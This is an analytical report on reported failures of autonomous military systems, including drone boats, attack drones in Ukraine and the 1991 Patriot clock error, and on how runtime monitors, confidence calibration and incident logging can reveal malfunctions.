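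Stopping is a sensible fallback for a single boat in trouble, but in a fleet the stopped boat becomes an obstacle for the next one. Testers who try boats one at a time would miss this. In April the Navy office that buys drone boats had praised a demonstration of the software controlling BlackSea's vessels as "a major step forward". The demonstration may well have been a success, but two accidents still followed by July.

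### Anduril's failures and its reply

More than a dozen drone boats failed in another Navy exercise off California in May 2025. They ran Lattice, control software made by the American arms company Anduril. According to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, the boats idled automatically because they had not followed their instructions. Crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning.

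The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) first reported that a dozen boats had stopped together during a Navy exercise. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* includes an excerpt quoting a follow-up report, in which four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody corrected the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Stopping was probably better than carrying on, but a dozen boats stopping together looks like a common-mode failure.

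Anduril's other failures that year were quite different. TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* lists a mechanical fault that damaged the engine of the Fury, an unmanned jet, and a test of the Anvil anti-drone system that started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* describes two crashes of the Altius, a drone that Anduril sells in reconnaissance and attack versions. One fell uncontrolled from 2.4 kilometres over an air base in Florida, and the other went into a spiral. In Ukraine, soldiers of the SBU security service found that Altius attack drones crashed and missed their targets, and stopped using them in 2024.

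Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, called the incidents Reuters had documented "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. According to DroneXL (2025), Prior also said the Altius had logged more than 2,000 hours in tests and deployments, but gave no success rate. The company argued in a blog post that failures are an unavoidable part of development. That is a reasonable defence of the crashes in Florida, because tests that look for a drone's limits should produce some failures, but it does not excuse the failures in Ukraine, where soldiers were trying to hit real targets.

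The 2,000 hours could represent 1,000 two-hour flights or 4,000 half-hour flights, and the total does not show how many flights ended in a hit. Reuters reported that it could not determine how many Altius test flights had failed.

The most recent hit rate reported for the Altius is 100%, in live-fire tests against targets at sea, according to OECD's *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor. At 95% confidence, the true hit rate could be as low as 37% if Taiwan fired three drones, or 74% if it fired ten. The result is also consistent with the Ukrainian complaints, because a target on open water is easier to pick out than one on a battlefield with jamming, and Anduril had two years to improve the drone.

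### Heat and hills at Fort Irwin

In July 2026 the US Army held Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day exercise at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert. About 10,000 participants tried more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations, according to DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*. A trained opposing force could act freely, which made the exercise much harder than a scripted demonstration.

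The Wall Street Journal later described the results. Minval Politika's *Стало известно о провале армии США в тестировании военных технологий с ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of its report, reports that servers overheated and batteries ran down as the temperature approached 43°C. Soldiers wrapped antennas in T-shirts soaked in iced water. An Anduril drone had to land early because of the heat, and others lost their links when they flew behind rocky ridges. To save charge and avoid losing aircraft, soldiers flew the drones for at most half their maximum flight time.

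The drones were not fully autonomous, and AI did not help their operators. Geekweek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy* adds that soldiers still had to control flights and restore lost connections. The exercise therefore produced much evidence about batteries, overheating and radios but little about whether software can choose targets correctly.

Some equipment did well in the Mojave exercise. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reports that a Shadow drone kept its link while the opposing force tried to jam it. The Army's own account, EIN Presswire's *Seeing Further, Striking Deeper*, leaves out the failures and describes a new long-range munition that "independently identified" and destroyed a threat after an aircraft launched it. This is one of the few reported results from the exercise that concern target selection,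 but the account gives neither the number of attempts nor the number of harmless vehicles nearby.

Soldiers also had to cut their flights short because of airspace restrictions, terrain and wind, according to Fakti.bg, citing the *WSJ*. A manufacturer's range figure does not account for any of these. Such details are more useful to a reviewer than a verdict on the whole exercise because they suggest specific questions about the test plan, such as whether anyone flew the drone behind a hill on a hot day.

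### BAE's gunnery trial

The British arms company BAE Systems has reported a successful trial of its Nautomate control system, which it fitted to a 14-metre fast boat and connected to a remotely operated gun. According to Naval Today, the system scored direct hits from about one kilometre, while a former Royal Marine who operated the gun by hand had to move in to about 500 metres for comparable results. BAE also said the system used less ammunition and coped with rough seas at speed.

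A target looks half as wide at 1,000 metres as at 500, so if the results really were comparable, the system's aiming errors were about half the size of the gunner's, ignoring wind and the natural spread of the bullets. That is plausible, because a computer can correct for a boat's motion many times a second.

BAE compared the system with only one gunner, though, and the account does not give the number of shots either fired. The trial also tested only the last step between detecting a target and firing at it. There was a human in the loop, because an operator had already identified the target as a threat and authorised the attack, and the gun could fire only at that target. In a separate scenario the boat identified and pursued a simulated threat by itself, but one pursuit cannot establish how often it would wrongly pursue a harmless vessel, such as a fishing boat.

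### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukraine has gained much more experience with AI guidance in combat than any exercise can provide. Most of it is with terminal guidance, or last-mile targeting, in which an operator picks the target and software can finish the attack even if jamming cuts the radio link.

The most widely quoted figures, from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, are that automatic guidance raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises them. CSIS based its report on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, not on a count of flights. The interviewees know the subject well, but the manufacturers sell the product.

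Kirichenko (2025) gives a similar hit rate with AI, about 80%, but a higher rate without it, 30–50%. AI guidance multiplies the hit rate by 3.5 to 8 on the CSIS figures and by 1.6 to 2.7 on Kirichenko's. The two sources differ mainly on how often drones hit without AI, which depends heavily on the pilot and the amount of jamming. If commanders give the guided drones to their best crews, part of the improvement is due to the crews' skill.

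The hit rate also depends on which flights people count. Suppose a unit tries to launch 100 drones, 40 fail or crash before the final approach, and 45 of the other 60 hit their targets. The hit rate is 75% per approach but 45% per attempted launch. A commander deciding how many drones to bring needs the 45% figure, though someone selling guidance software could honestly quote 75%.

Ukraine has begun to test the technology under common rules. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a September 2026 trial involving seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Teams had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products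 for purchase.

Testing drones in the same scenario with a clear pass mark is an improvement on interviews. But the pass mark is two hits in three attempts, which a drone with hit probability p reaches with probability 3p² − 2p³, so a drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing. At 95% confidence, two hits in three attempts are compatible with a true hit rate as low as 14%. The published rules also include no test of whether the drone would avoid attacking other vehicles.

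Ukraine's Ministry of Defence also states that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year, but the hit rate would have halved if the number of AI-guided flights had increased twentyfold over the same period. The ministry's *Smart weapons* gives a more informative figure for software that searches battlefield video, which detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown. The ministry does not say how often the software flags something that is not enemy equipment.

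### Two German drones

Unusually detailed figures exist for the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing. Militarnyi's *WELT* describes a Ukrainian document, submitted to the German defence ministry, that says the drone hit its target in 5 of 14 cases. The reported causes of failure were an unstable video link, limited ability to acquire targets, and rigid touch controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres, while Russian air defences played little part.

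Five hits in 14 is 36%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 65%. Militarnyi also reports that only a quarter of the drones launched in separate front-line tests. If both figures applied to the same drones, and the 14 cases included only drones that got into the air, 100 attempted launches would produce 25 flights and about nine hits.

These results contain little evidence about AI targeting. The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues* reports, citing a German military presentation, that some of the drones lacked the AI parts for terminal guidance, navigation and finding targets. UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* attributes failed launches to mechanical problems with the catapult. Jamming also cut the link to the operators, the problem that terminal guidance is supposed to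 solve.

Helsing disputes much of this. It denied a high failure rate at take-off and called the officially documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026). It also told The Defense Post that the presentation was unverified, and that Ukraine had approved the drone for the front and ordered more than 1,000. The order is some evidence of Ukraine's confidence in the drone, but weaker evidence because Germany pays for it.

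The Virtus, from another German company, Stark, missed on all four attempts in British and German trials in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited by DroneXL (2026). By December, Germany's top general, Carsten Breuer, was citing hit probabilities above 90% for German-made attack drones. If the Virtus had already had a hit rate of 90% in October, the chance of four misses in a row would have been 1 in 10,000. Either Stark had fixed the drone or the later tests were easier, and telling which would require knowing what changed between the trials.

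### Was the autonomous mode on?

Many weapons can run with or without their autonomous functions, so an outsider who learns that a drone hit something may not know whether a person or the software chose the target. The best-known dispute concerns the Kargu-2, a small armed quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had used drones and autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2 against retreating soldiers in Libya in 2020. The panel said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

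The panel described what it believed the Kargu-2 could do, but it did not state that one had chosen its own target in that attack or that one had killed anybody. Many newspapers nevertheless concluded that a robot had hunted down people by itself for the first time. STM replied that the drone cannot attack until an operator presses a button. Because the panel's wording does not establish what the drone did, the episode cannot count as either a success or a failure of autonomous targeting.

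The evidence is better for a Russian drone that killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, operators sent the drone towards the station and software chose the target in the final stretch. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to steer around a building and exploded nearby.

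International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that investigators found small Nvidia computers and no communication antennas in the wreckage of that drone and others from the region. They also said they had read data listing the kinds of object the system would attack. Most of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in the story, but Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs. An operator cannot steer a drone that has no way to receive a signal, so the evidence of autonomy is much stronger here than in Libya.

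The drone made a navigation error, but better navigation would have brought it to the propane tanks. Unless the station had some military use, attacking it would also have been a wrong engagement, and the people who sent the drone there would bear much of the blame.

Accounts conflict on how autonomously Ukraine's own drones operate. CSIS found no system on the battlefield that searched for, selected and attacked targets entirely by itself. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites experts who say that Hornet drones can identify and track targets after being launched towards a general area. Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human makes the final decision. Newer drones may have made the CSIS finding out of date, but a hit rate that combines different modes of control does not apply to any one mode.

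### Which failures concern autonomy

Some of the reported causes above have little to do with the software that steers a weapon or chooses its target.

| Failure | Reported cause | Does it concern autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| One drone boat hit another that had stalled | Software faults, poor communication between systems, human error | Yes, mainly through integration |
| A dozen Lattice boats idled | Boats did not follow instructions | Yes, in control software |
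| Fury engine damaged | Mechanical fault | No |
| Drones cut flights short at Fort Irwin | Heat and weak batteries | No |
| Drones lost behind ridges | Broken radio links | Indirectly |
| HX-2s failed to launch | Catapult | No |
| HX-2s missed | Video link, target acquisition, controls | Partly |
| Russian drone exploded beside a building | Failed to steer around it | Yes, in navigation |

None of these is a confirmed case of software mistaking one kind of object for another, the error that may worry a reviewer of an autonomous weapon most. Such errors could still be common. Faulty batteries and catapults stop a weapon before its software can make such an error, and it is seldom clear from a burnt-out vehicle why a drone struck it.

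Broken control links matter indirectly, because they give armies a reason to add autonomy. A remotely piloted drone that loses its signal behind a hill usually misses or crashes. The same drone with software to finish the attack will hit more targets, but it may also hit the wrong ones. A lower rate of lost drones therefore does not prove that the weapon has become safer for bystanders.

### The missing denominators

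For most of these systems, the public knows of a few failures but not the number of uses or the share of failures that became public. A rough estimate of the failure rate is K/(N × r), where K is the number of publicly known failures, N is the number of uses and r is that share.

Suppose journalists find ten failures of a drone. The failure rate would be 0.1% if an army used the drone 10,000 times and every failure became public, but 10% if the army used it 1,000 times and only one failure in ten became public.

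The share of results that becomes public also varies between products. Anduril and Helsing attract journalists' attention, so newspapers are more likely to report their failures than those of an obscure supplier with a worse drone. The public learns of successes mostly from manufacturers and armed forces, who choose which ones to announce. Combining the two kinds of report does not cancel out their biases, because nobody knows how large either bias is.

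An army could learn more from its own records if it logged every attempted launch, the software version, the mode and the result. To calculate a rate of wrong engagements, it would also need to know how many non-target vehicles the drone saw and left alone. This data is hard to collect because attack drones destroy their memory when they explode, and jamming stops them from transmitting the data first. The best-recorded flights are therefore those with working links, which were probably also the easier ones. If 60 drones out of 100 send back data and 48 of those hit their targets, the recorded hit rate is 80%. Because the results of the other 40 are unknown, the true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 88%.

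## Recognising a malfunction in time

When a drone's battery dies or its launch catapult jams, the crew knows at once that something is wrong. But in a silent failure, the system keeps working and gives no sign that its output is wrong. For example, a drone that mistakes an excavator for an armoured vehicle flies normally, reports a high confidence score and fires.

A system can also fail without warning by not detecting something that is there. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes object detectors that confidently report an empty scene when people are present. If a drone uses such a detector to check for bystanders before it fires, its operator cannot tell from the detector's output whether the street is empty or the detector has missed a crowd.

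Engineers try to catch malfunctions with runtime monitors, components that watch a system in use and raise an alarm or limit its actions when something looks abnormal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* recommends monitoring the sensor data, the surroundings, the flow of data, the model's response time and its outputs.

### Sensors, boundaries and drift

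The simplest monitors compare two measurements of the same thing. Suppose a drone's satellite receiver places it 60 metres further north than its motion sensors do. If their typical errors are 10 and 15 metres, the two readings usually differ by √(10² + 15²), or about 18 metres, when both systems are working properly, so this difference is 3.3 times the usual size.

A monitor might raise the alarm when two sensors' readings differ by more than three times the standard deviation of their normal difference. Working sensors with normally distributed errors exceed that limit in about 3 comparisons out of 1,000. If the monitor compared them once a second and the errors were independent, it would give a false alarm about every six minutes. Engineers can set the monitor to wait for several large disagreements in a row, but this also delays real alarms. Comparing two sensors can show that one is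 wrong, but not which one. With a third sensor, the monitor can follow the majority, unless the same dust or damage has affected two of them.

A monitor can check whether the drone is inside its permitted area with a subtraction, but it has to act before the drone reaches the edge. For a drone flying at 30 metres a second, with two seconds to react and a possible position error of 20 metres, the monitor must act 80 metres inside the boundary. Checking the time limit requires only a clock. Rules like these are easy to verify, but a monitor that receives the wrong position can let the drone leave the area without raising an alarm.

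Drift is harder to spot because each step is small. One common method keeps a running total of deviations from expected behaviour:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + x − k)

Here x is the latest deviation and k is a small allowance for normal variation. Random deviations mostly cancel out, but persistent ones add up. If k is 0.5, the alarm limit is 5 and every reading is 1 unit too high, the total reaches the limit after ten readings.

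A monitor can also count the weapon's decisions. If a drone normally flags 2 vehicles in 100 as targets, it will flag 7 or more in a batch of 100 only about once in 250 batches. Some monitors gain time by looking ahead. The review of out-of-distribution detection describes one for an autonomous ship that predicts the ship's next state and checks whether that state would be unfamiliar.

### A fault or a rare event

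Muffy Calder told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that an error and a rare event can look alike. If a drone suddenly flags seven vehicles in 100, its lens may be dirty, or an enemy column may have arrived.

Suppose a sensor falsely reports an incoming missile in one reading out of 10,000, while a real missile appears in one reading out of a million. When the sensor reports a missile, a fault is about 100 times as likely as an attack. A monitor that dismissed every report would be right about 99% of them but miss every attack.

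More data from the same sensor may not help, since a broken sensor can repeat its error. A second sensor with the same error rate and no shared faults would help a great deal, because the two would falsely report a missile at the same time only once in 100 million readings. If both report one, an attack is about 100 times as likely as a fault. Stanislav Petrov had no second sensor in 1983, but he could draw on his knowledge of strategy. A drone over a road often has only one camera and lacks such knowledge.

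### Why a wrong answer can come with high confidence

Jurriaan van Diggelen advised the Lords that a machine should alert its operator when its confidence is low or it encounters something new. However, a machine's confidence often does not fall when it makes mistakes, so these alerts can fail to warn the operator of a malfunction.

Many recognisers first give each possible label a raw score, z, which can be any number. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) explains the usual next step, called softmax, which turns these scores into confidences between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

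confidence in label k = exp(zₖ) / sum of exp(z) over all labels

Suppose a recogniser has only the labels "tank", "truck" and "car", and gives an object raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for them. Its confidence in "tank" is 94%. A second object with raw scores of −6, −9 and −10 also gets 94%, because only the differences between the scores matter. The second object may look very little like a tank, but it looks even less like a truck or a car, and the recogniser has no label for "something else".

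Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A model that has learned only to tell trucks from cars may label a dog as a truck with high confidence if the dog has the features the model uses to distinguish trucks from cars. The model's confidence measures how strongly it favours one label over the other, not whether either label fits.

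Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) gives the usual example that about 60% of predictions made with 0.6 confidence should be correct. To measure calibration error, researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model makes 800 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and another 200 with 60% confidence and gets 50% right. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.06.

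A model that is well calibrated on familiar images may become poorly calibrated when conditions change. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models that label satellite and aerial images, adding artificial cloud to the pictures. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud, which covered the whole picture. No model could be expected to label a fully covered picture accurately, but the models also remained overconfident, which should worry a reviewer. Their calibration error was typically below 0.04 on clear images, but between 0.32 and 0.82 under the heaviest cloud.

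Calibration on clear images also barely predicted which models would be well calibrated under cloud. Models trained on satellite or aerial images became more overconfident than general-purpose ones, so specialised training does not guarantee better warnings.

The usual remedies did not restore calibration either. One is to divide all the raw scores by a fixed number before applying softmax. Dividing 4, 1 and 0 by two lowers the confidence in "tank" from 94% to 74% without changing the answer. Developers choose the number using familiar images, and Lehmann and colleagues found that it could not make up for the damage done by cloud. Averaging five versions of each model also failed to make up for it. A third method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

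A model that gets most images wrong will still be unreliable if it abstains only on the few where its confidence is lowest. If it gets 15 images out of 100 right, discarding the ten it is least sure of leaves at most 15 correct answers out of 90, or 17%.

Recalibrating a detector's confidence scores can make it seem more reliable than it is. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues on foggy street scenes, in which adjusting the scores improved calibration but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. The paper also warns that a threshold set on familiar data does not guarantee any particular miss rate when the weather changes.

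An army that can find out what its drones hit could monitor their calibration in service by comparing their confidence with the results. If only 60 of the last 100 targets that a drone labelled with 95% confidence were real, the drone is no longer well calibrated.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

Another group of monitors ignores the answer and asks whether the picture resembles the training data. Some measure simple properties. If the training pictures have an average brightness of 120, with a standard deviation of 20, a picture with a brightness of 190 is 3.5 standard deviations away. Others take the list of numbers, x, that a recogniser computes internally from the picture, and measure its distance from the average list, μ, for each known label:

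D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The matrix Σ describes how the numbers normally vary together. The monitor raises an alarm if even the nearest label is too far away.

These distances miss anything that the recogniser never learned to detect. Li and colleagues trained a recogniser on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They measured how often the distance method rated a random dog picture as stranger than a random picture from the familiar categories. Guessing would score 50%, and the method scored 53.7%, because training had never required the recogniser to tell cats from dogs.

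Methods based on a model's confidence also did badly. Li and colleagues tested them on 14 models, with the methods set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the methods also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. Larger models and more training data improved the results, but slowly.

Adding an "anything else" label works only if its training examples resemble what turns up later. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. A weapon trained with tractors as its "other" vehicles might also fail to reject an excavator.

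Published tests may also overstate how well these monitors work. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindMeIfYouCan* that the usual tests hide cases in which a detector ignores an unknown object altogether. If the detector produces no output for an object, the monitor has no confidence score to check.

A monitor should look for likely mistakes as well as unfamiliar images. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a monitor on images labelled by whether a detector had missed anyone. It compares the detector's internal numbers with those of a larger, general-purpose vision model and treats a mismatch as a warning. On familiar images, it scored 93% at distinguishing those where the detector had missed someone from the rest, while three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar input scored between 52% and 54%.

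With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all the images. The monitor raises the detection rate by rejecting difficult images and does not find anyone the detector missed.

The advantage shrinks on new kinds of picture. On cartoons, sketches, paintings and bad weather, the monitor's score fell to 80%. In bad weather, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for both familiar and new kinds of picture, but its results average only 34% for the new kinds. The second model also takes time to run, which matters when a drone has only seconds left.

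### Three monitors on a runway

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined three kinds of monitor on a system that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within permitted limits. The second checked whether the picture's brightness, colour saturation, detail and edges were within the range of the training pictures. The third recorded the ranges of the system's internal values when it answered correctly, and flagged any new answer whose values fell outside those ranges.

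The recogniser made mistakes on about 20% of the 2,212 test images. The table converts the published results into shares of the wrong and right answers.

| Monitor | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Permitted conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model behaviour | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
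| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the right answers, or 31% of all images. The error rate among the images they accepted was therefore only slightly lower than before. Rejecting images at random would have left the error rate at 20.2%, and the first two monitors did hardly better than that.

The monitors were deliberately simple, so better ones should improve on these figures. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these reject too much for safety-critical use.

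In the heaviest artificial fog, by contrast, the unfamiliar-input monitor caught 96% of the errors but also rejected 94% of the right answers. In effect it had detected the fog, which is useful if the weapon should not operate in fog. Under a moderate frosted-glass blur, the recogniser's error rate nearly doubled to 39%, and the monitor caught only about one error in six.

### How many alarms are real

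Suppose an army flies 1,000 missions, a fault affects 1% of them, and a monitor detects 90% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The monitor detects nine of the ten faults and raises false alarms on about 50 of the other 990 missions. Only nine of the roughly 59 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

For half the alarms to indicate real faults, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%. Detecting every fault instead of 90% of them would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 15% to 17%.

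The monitor is still useful. When it raises no alarm, the chance of a fault falls from 1% to about 0.1%. Aborting 50 sound missions to stop nine faulty ones may also be justified, depending on what the faulty missions would have hit and who was relying on the sound ones. But after many false alarms, crews may start to ignore the monitor.

The same monitor's alarms are much more reliable where faults are common. If dust causes a fault on 20% of missions, about 82% of its alarms are real. Requiring two independent monitors to agree, each as good as the first, would also raise the share of real alarms, to about 77% at the original 1% fault rate, but the pair would catch only 81% of faults.

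A reviewer should also ask whether the 5% false-alarm rate applies to each mission or to each check. If a monitor checks once a minute for half an hour, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would raise at least one false alarm on 79% of missions without a malfunction, assuming the checks are independent. To keep the rate at 5% per mission, the rate per check would have to be about 0.17%.

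### Taddeo's comparison system

In April 2023 Mariarosaria Taddeo told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee about another way to warn of a malfunction. An army would run one system in the field and an identical one under controlled conditions, and flag any difference in their behaviour above a set threshold. Taddeo was mainly worried about an opponent who changes a system's behaviour just enough to benefit, but too little for its users to notice in time.

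Taddeo admitted that this would take time and resources, but thought the risks in defence justified it. A more serious limit is that nobody can intervene once some weapons are on their way, so the warning could help only with the next weapon. Baroness Doocey, a member of the committee, understood the proposal but was not sure she agreed with it.

What can be learned from comparing the field system with its copy depends on the inputs each receives. If engineers replay the field system's recorded data through the copy, any difference in output points to tampering or damage. But the comparison won't reveal an error that both systems make, such as mistaking the same excavator for an armoured vehicle. If the copy operates on a test range instead, the comparison can reveal a wider range of problems, but some differences will arise only because conditions on the range differ from those in a city.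 Either way, the army needs data from the field, which attack drones often cannot send back.

The proposal therefore works better for patrol drones and air defence systems, which stay in use and can send back data, than for weapons that fly once.

### Dhahran, February 1991

The Patriot failure at Dhahran is unusually well documented, mainly in GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). The Patriot's designers intended it to shoot down Soviet aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to stay in one place for only a few hours. In the Gulf War, crews kept it in fixed positions and used it against Scud missiles, which flew at about five times the speed of sound.

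When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar then searched only the range gate, a small area around that point. If the object appeared there, the computer treated it as a Scud and tracked it.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, like one third in decimals, and the computer cut it off to fit a 24-bit register. The calculated time was therefore too small by about one part in a million, so the error grew steadily while the system ran.

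| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the target was outside the range gate.

In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the computer scientist Robert Skeel explains that the Patriot's timing error should not have mattered. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if both times are wrong by almost the same amount, the errors cancel. But when programmers adapted the software for fast missiles, they added a more accurate time conversion and failed to insert it everywhere it was needed. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left nearly the whole error in the result.

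On 11 February 1991 the army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the system's range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of operation. At a shift of 50%, the system would lose a Scud. Since the shift grew steadily, it would reach 50% after about 20 hours, but officials did not work this out. They thought the Israeli experience was atypical.

They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but didn't say how long that was. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. An instruction to do this every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 20%.

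On 25 February Alpha Battery, which was protecting the air base at Dhahran, had been running for more than 100 hours. When a Scud came in, the radar searched in the wrong place and the battery did not engage. The missile killed 28 people and wounded 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The corrected software arrived the next day. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

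This was a silent failure, because a radar searching the wrong patch of sky finds nothing, just as it would if no missile were coming. A monitor that counted running hours could have given a warning days earlier. Taddeo's comparison would have worked only if somebody had regularly restarted the second system, since an identical Patriot that had also run for 100 hours would have had the same error.

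Even with a correct clock, the Patriot might not have stopped the Scud that hit the barracks. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two main documents did not support the project manager's claim that Patriots had succeeded against 70% of Scuds.

### What a warning permits

A warning helps only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose a drone flying at 30 metres a second selects a target 600 metres away, 20 seconds before impact. If the monitor takes two seconds to issue a warning, the radio link one second to transmit it, the operator ten seconds to decide and the drone three seconds to turn away, the attack can be aborted with four seconds to spare. At 60 metres a second, the drone would reach the target in ten seconds, so the operator's decision alone would take all the available time.

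The monitor could abort the attack by itself in those last seconds, but then every false alarm would also abort an attack. Taddeo told the Lords that people must always be able to stop the machine and that a kill switch was crucial. A kill switch for a drone needs a working radio link, and it can't stop an unguided weapon that the drone has already fired.

A weapon that enters a safe mode switches to simpler behaviour that its designers expect to do less harm. An armed drone could block its firing circuit within a fraction of a second and then spend several minutes flying home. There is some evidence that monitors can detect a fault in time to trigger such a response. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a space-debris project in which engineers deliberately introduced faults into a robotic arm and runtime monitors detected them.

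Switching off can be a safe mode for one weapon, but an air defence system that does so leaves people undefended. During the 60 to 90 seconds that a Patriot needed to restart, a Scud could travel 100 to 150 kilometres. Crews would therefore have had to schedule restarts for quiet moments instead of waiting for an alarm. Installing new software took at least one to two hours.

If the fault may affect every copy, commanders can suspend the whole fleet. Sending the order might take minutes, but somebody first has to recognise that the fault is shared. At Dhahran, two weeks passed between the Israeli data and the attack. If an army flies 1,000 drones a day and 1% of them engage the wrong target, a two-week delay would mean about 140 wrong engagements.

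### Reporting incidents and near misses

A single unit may not see enough failures to recognise a shared fault. Suppose 50 units fly 20 missions each and 1% of the missions fail. On average, about 41 units will see no failures and eight will see one, which they could easily dismiss as bad luck. An office that receives reports from all 50 units will see ten failures.

Van Diggelen told the Lords that safe organisations have a culture in which everybody logs incidents. For an autonomous weapon, a useful log would include the software version, how long the system had been running, every alarm and what the crew later found. It should also cover near misses, such as an operator stopping an attack on a tractor, because the software error is the same as if the attack had gone ahead. If operators stop nine out of ten wrong attacks, an army that logs only completed attacks will lose 90% of the evidence.

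People can forget or misjudge what happened, so the weapon should also record its own data. The Patriot had no built-in recorder. American commanders had portable recorders but chose not to use them for fear of shutting the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and their recordings showed the shift in the range gate. The American fear was understandable in the middle of a war, which is a good reason to build in a recorder and test it beforehand.

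An army also needs these records to check its monitors, because it can calculate what share of faults they catch only if it also investigates missions that went wrong with no alarm. It should decide in advance how many failure reports in a day will lead it to suspend the fleet. If it expects an average of one failure a day, five or more would occur on the same day by chance less than twice a year, so five would be a reasonable threshold for stopping flights and investigating. A single report should be enough if it describes a fault that every copy of the weapon must share.

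## Dividing decisions between operator and machine

A reviewer needs to know how a weapon divides decisions between its operator and its software, including whether to attack and how to respond when a monitor raises an alarm. The operator can approve each attack, supervise the weapon with the power to veto attacks, or exercise prior control by setting the weapon's rules before the mission.

With approval, the drone over the road sends the operator a picture of a vehicle and fires only if the operator approves. With a veto, it shows the operator its target and fires after, say, 15 seconds unless the operator stops it. With prior control, the operator might program it before launch to attack armoured vehicles on one stretch of road between six and seven in the morning, and to hold fire whenever it detects people on foot.

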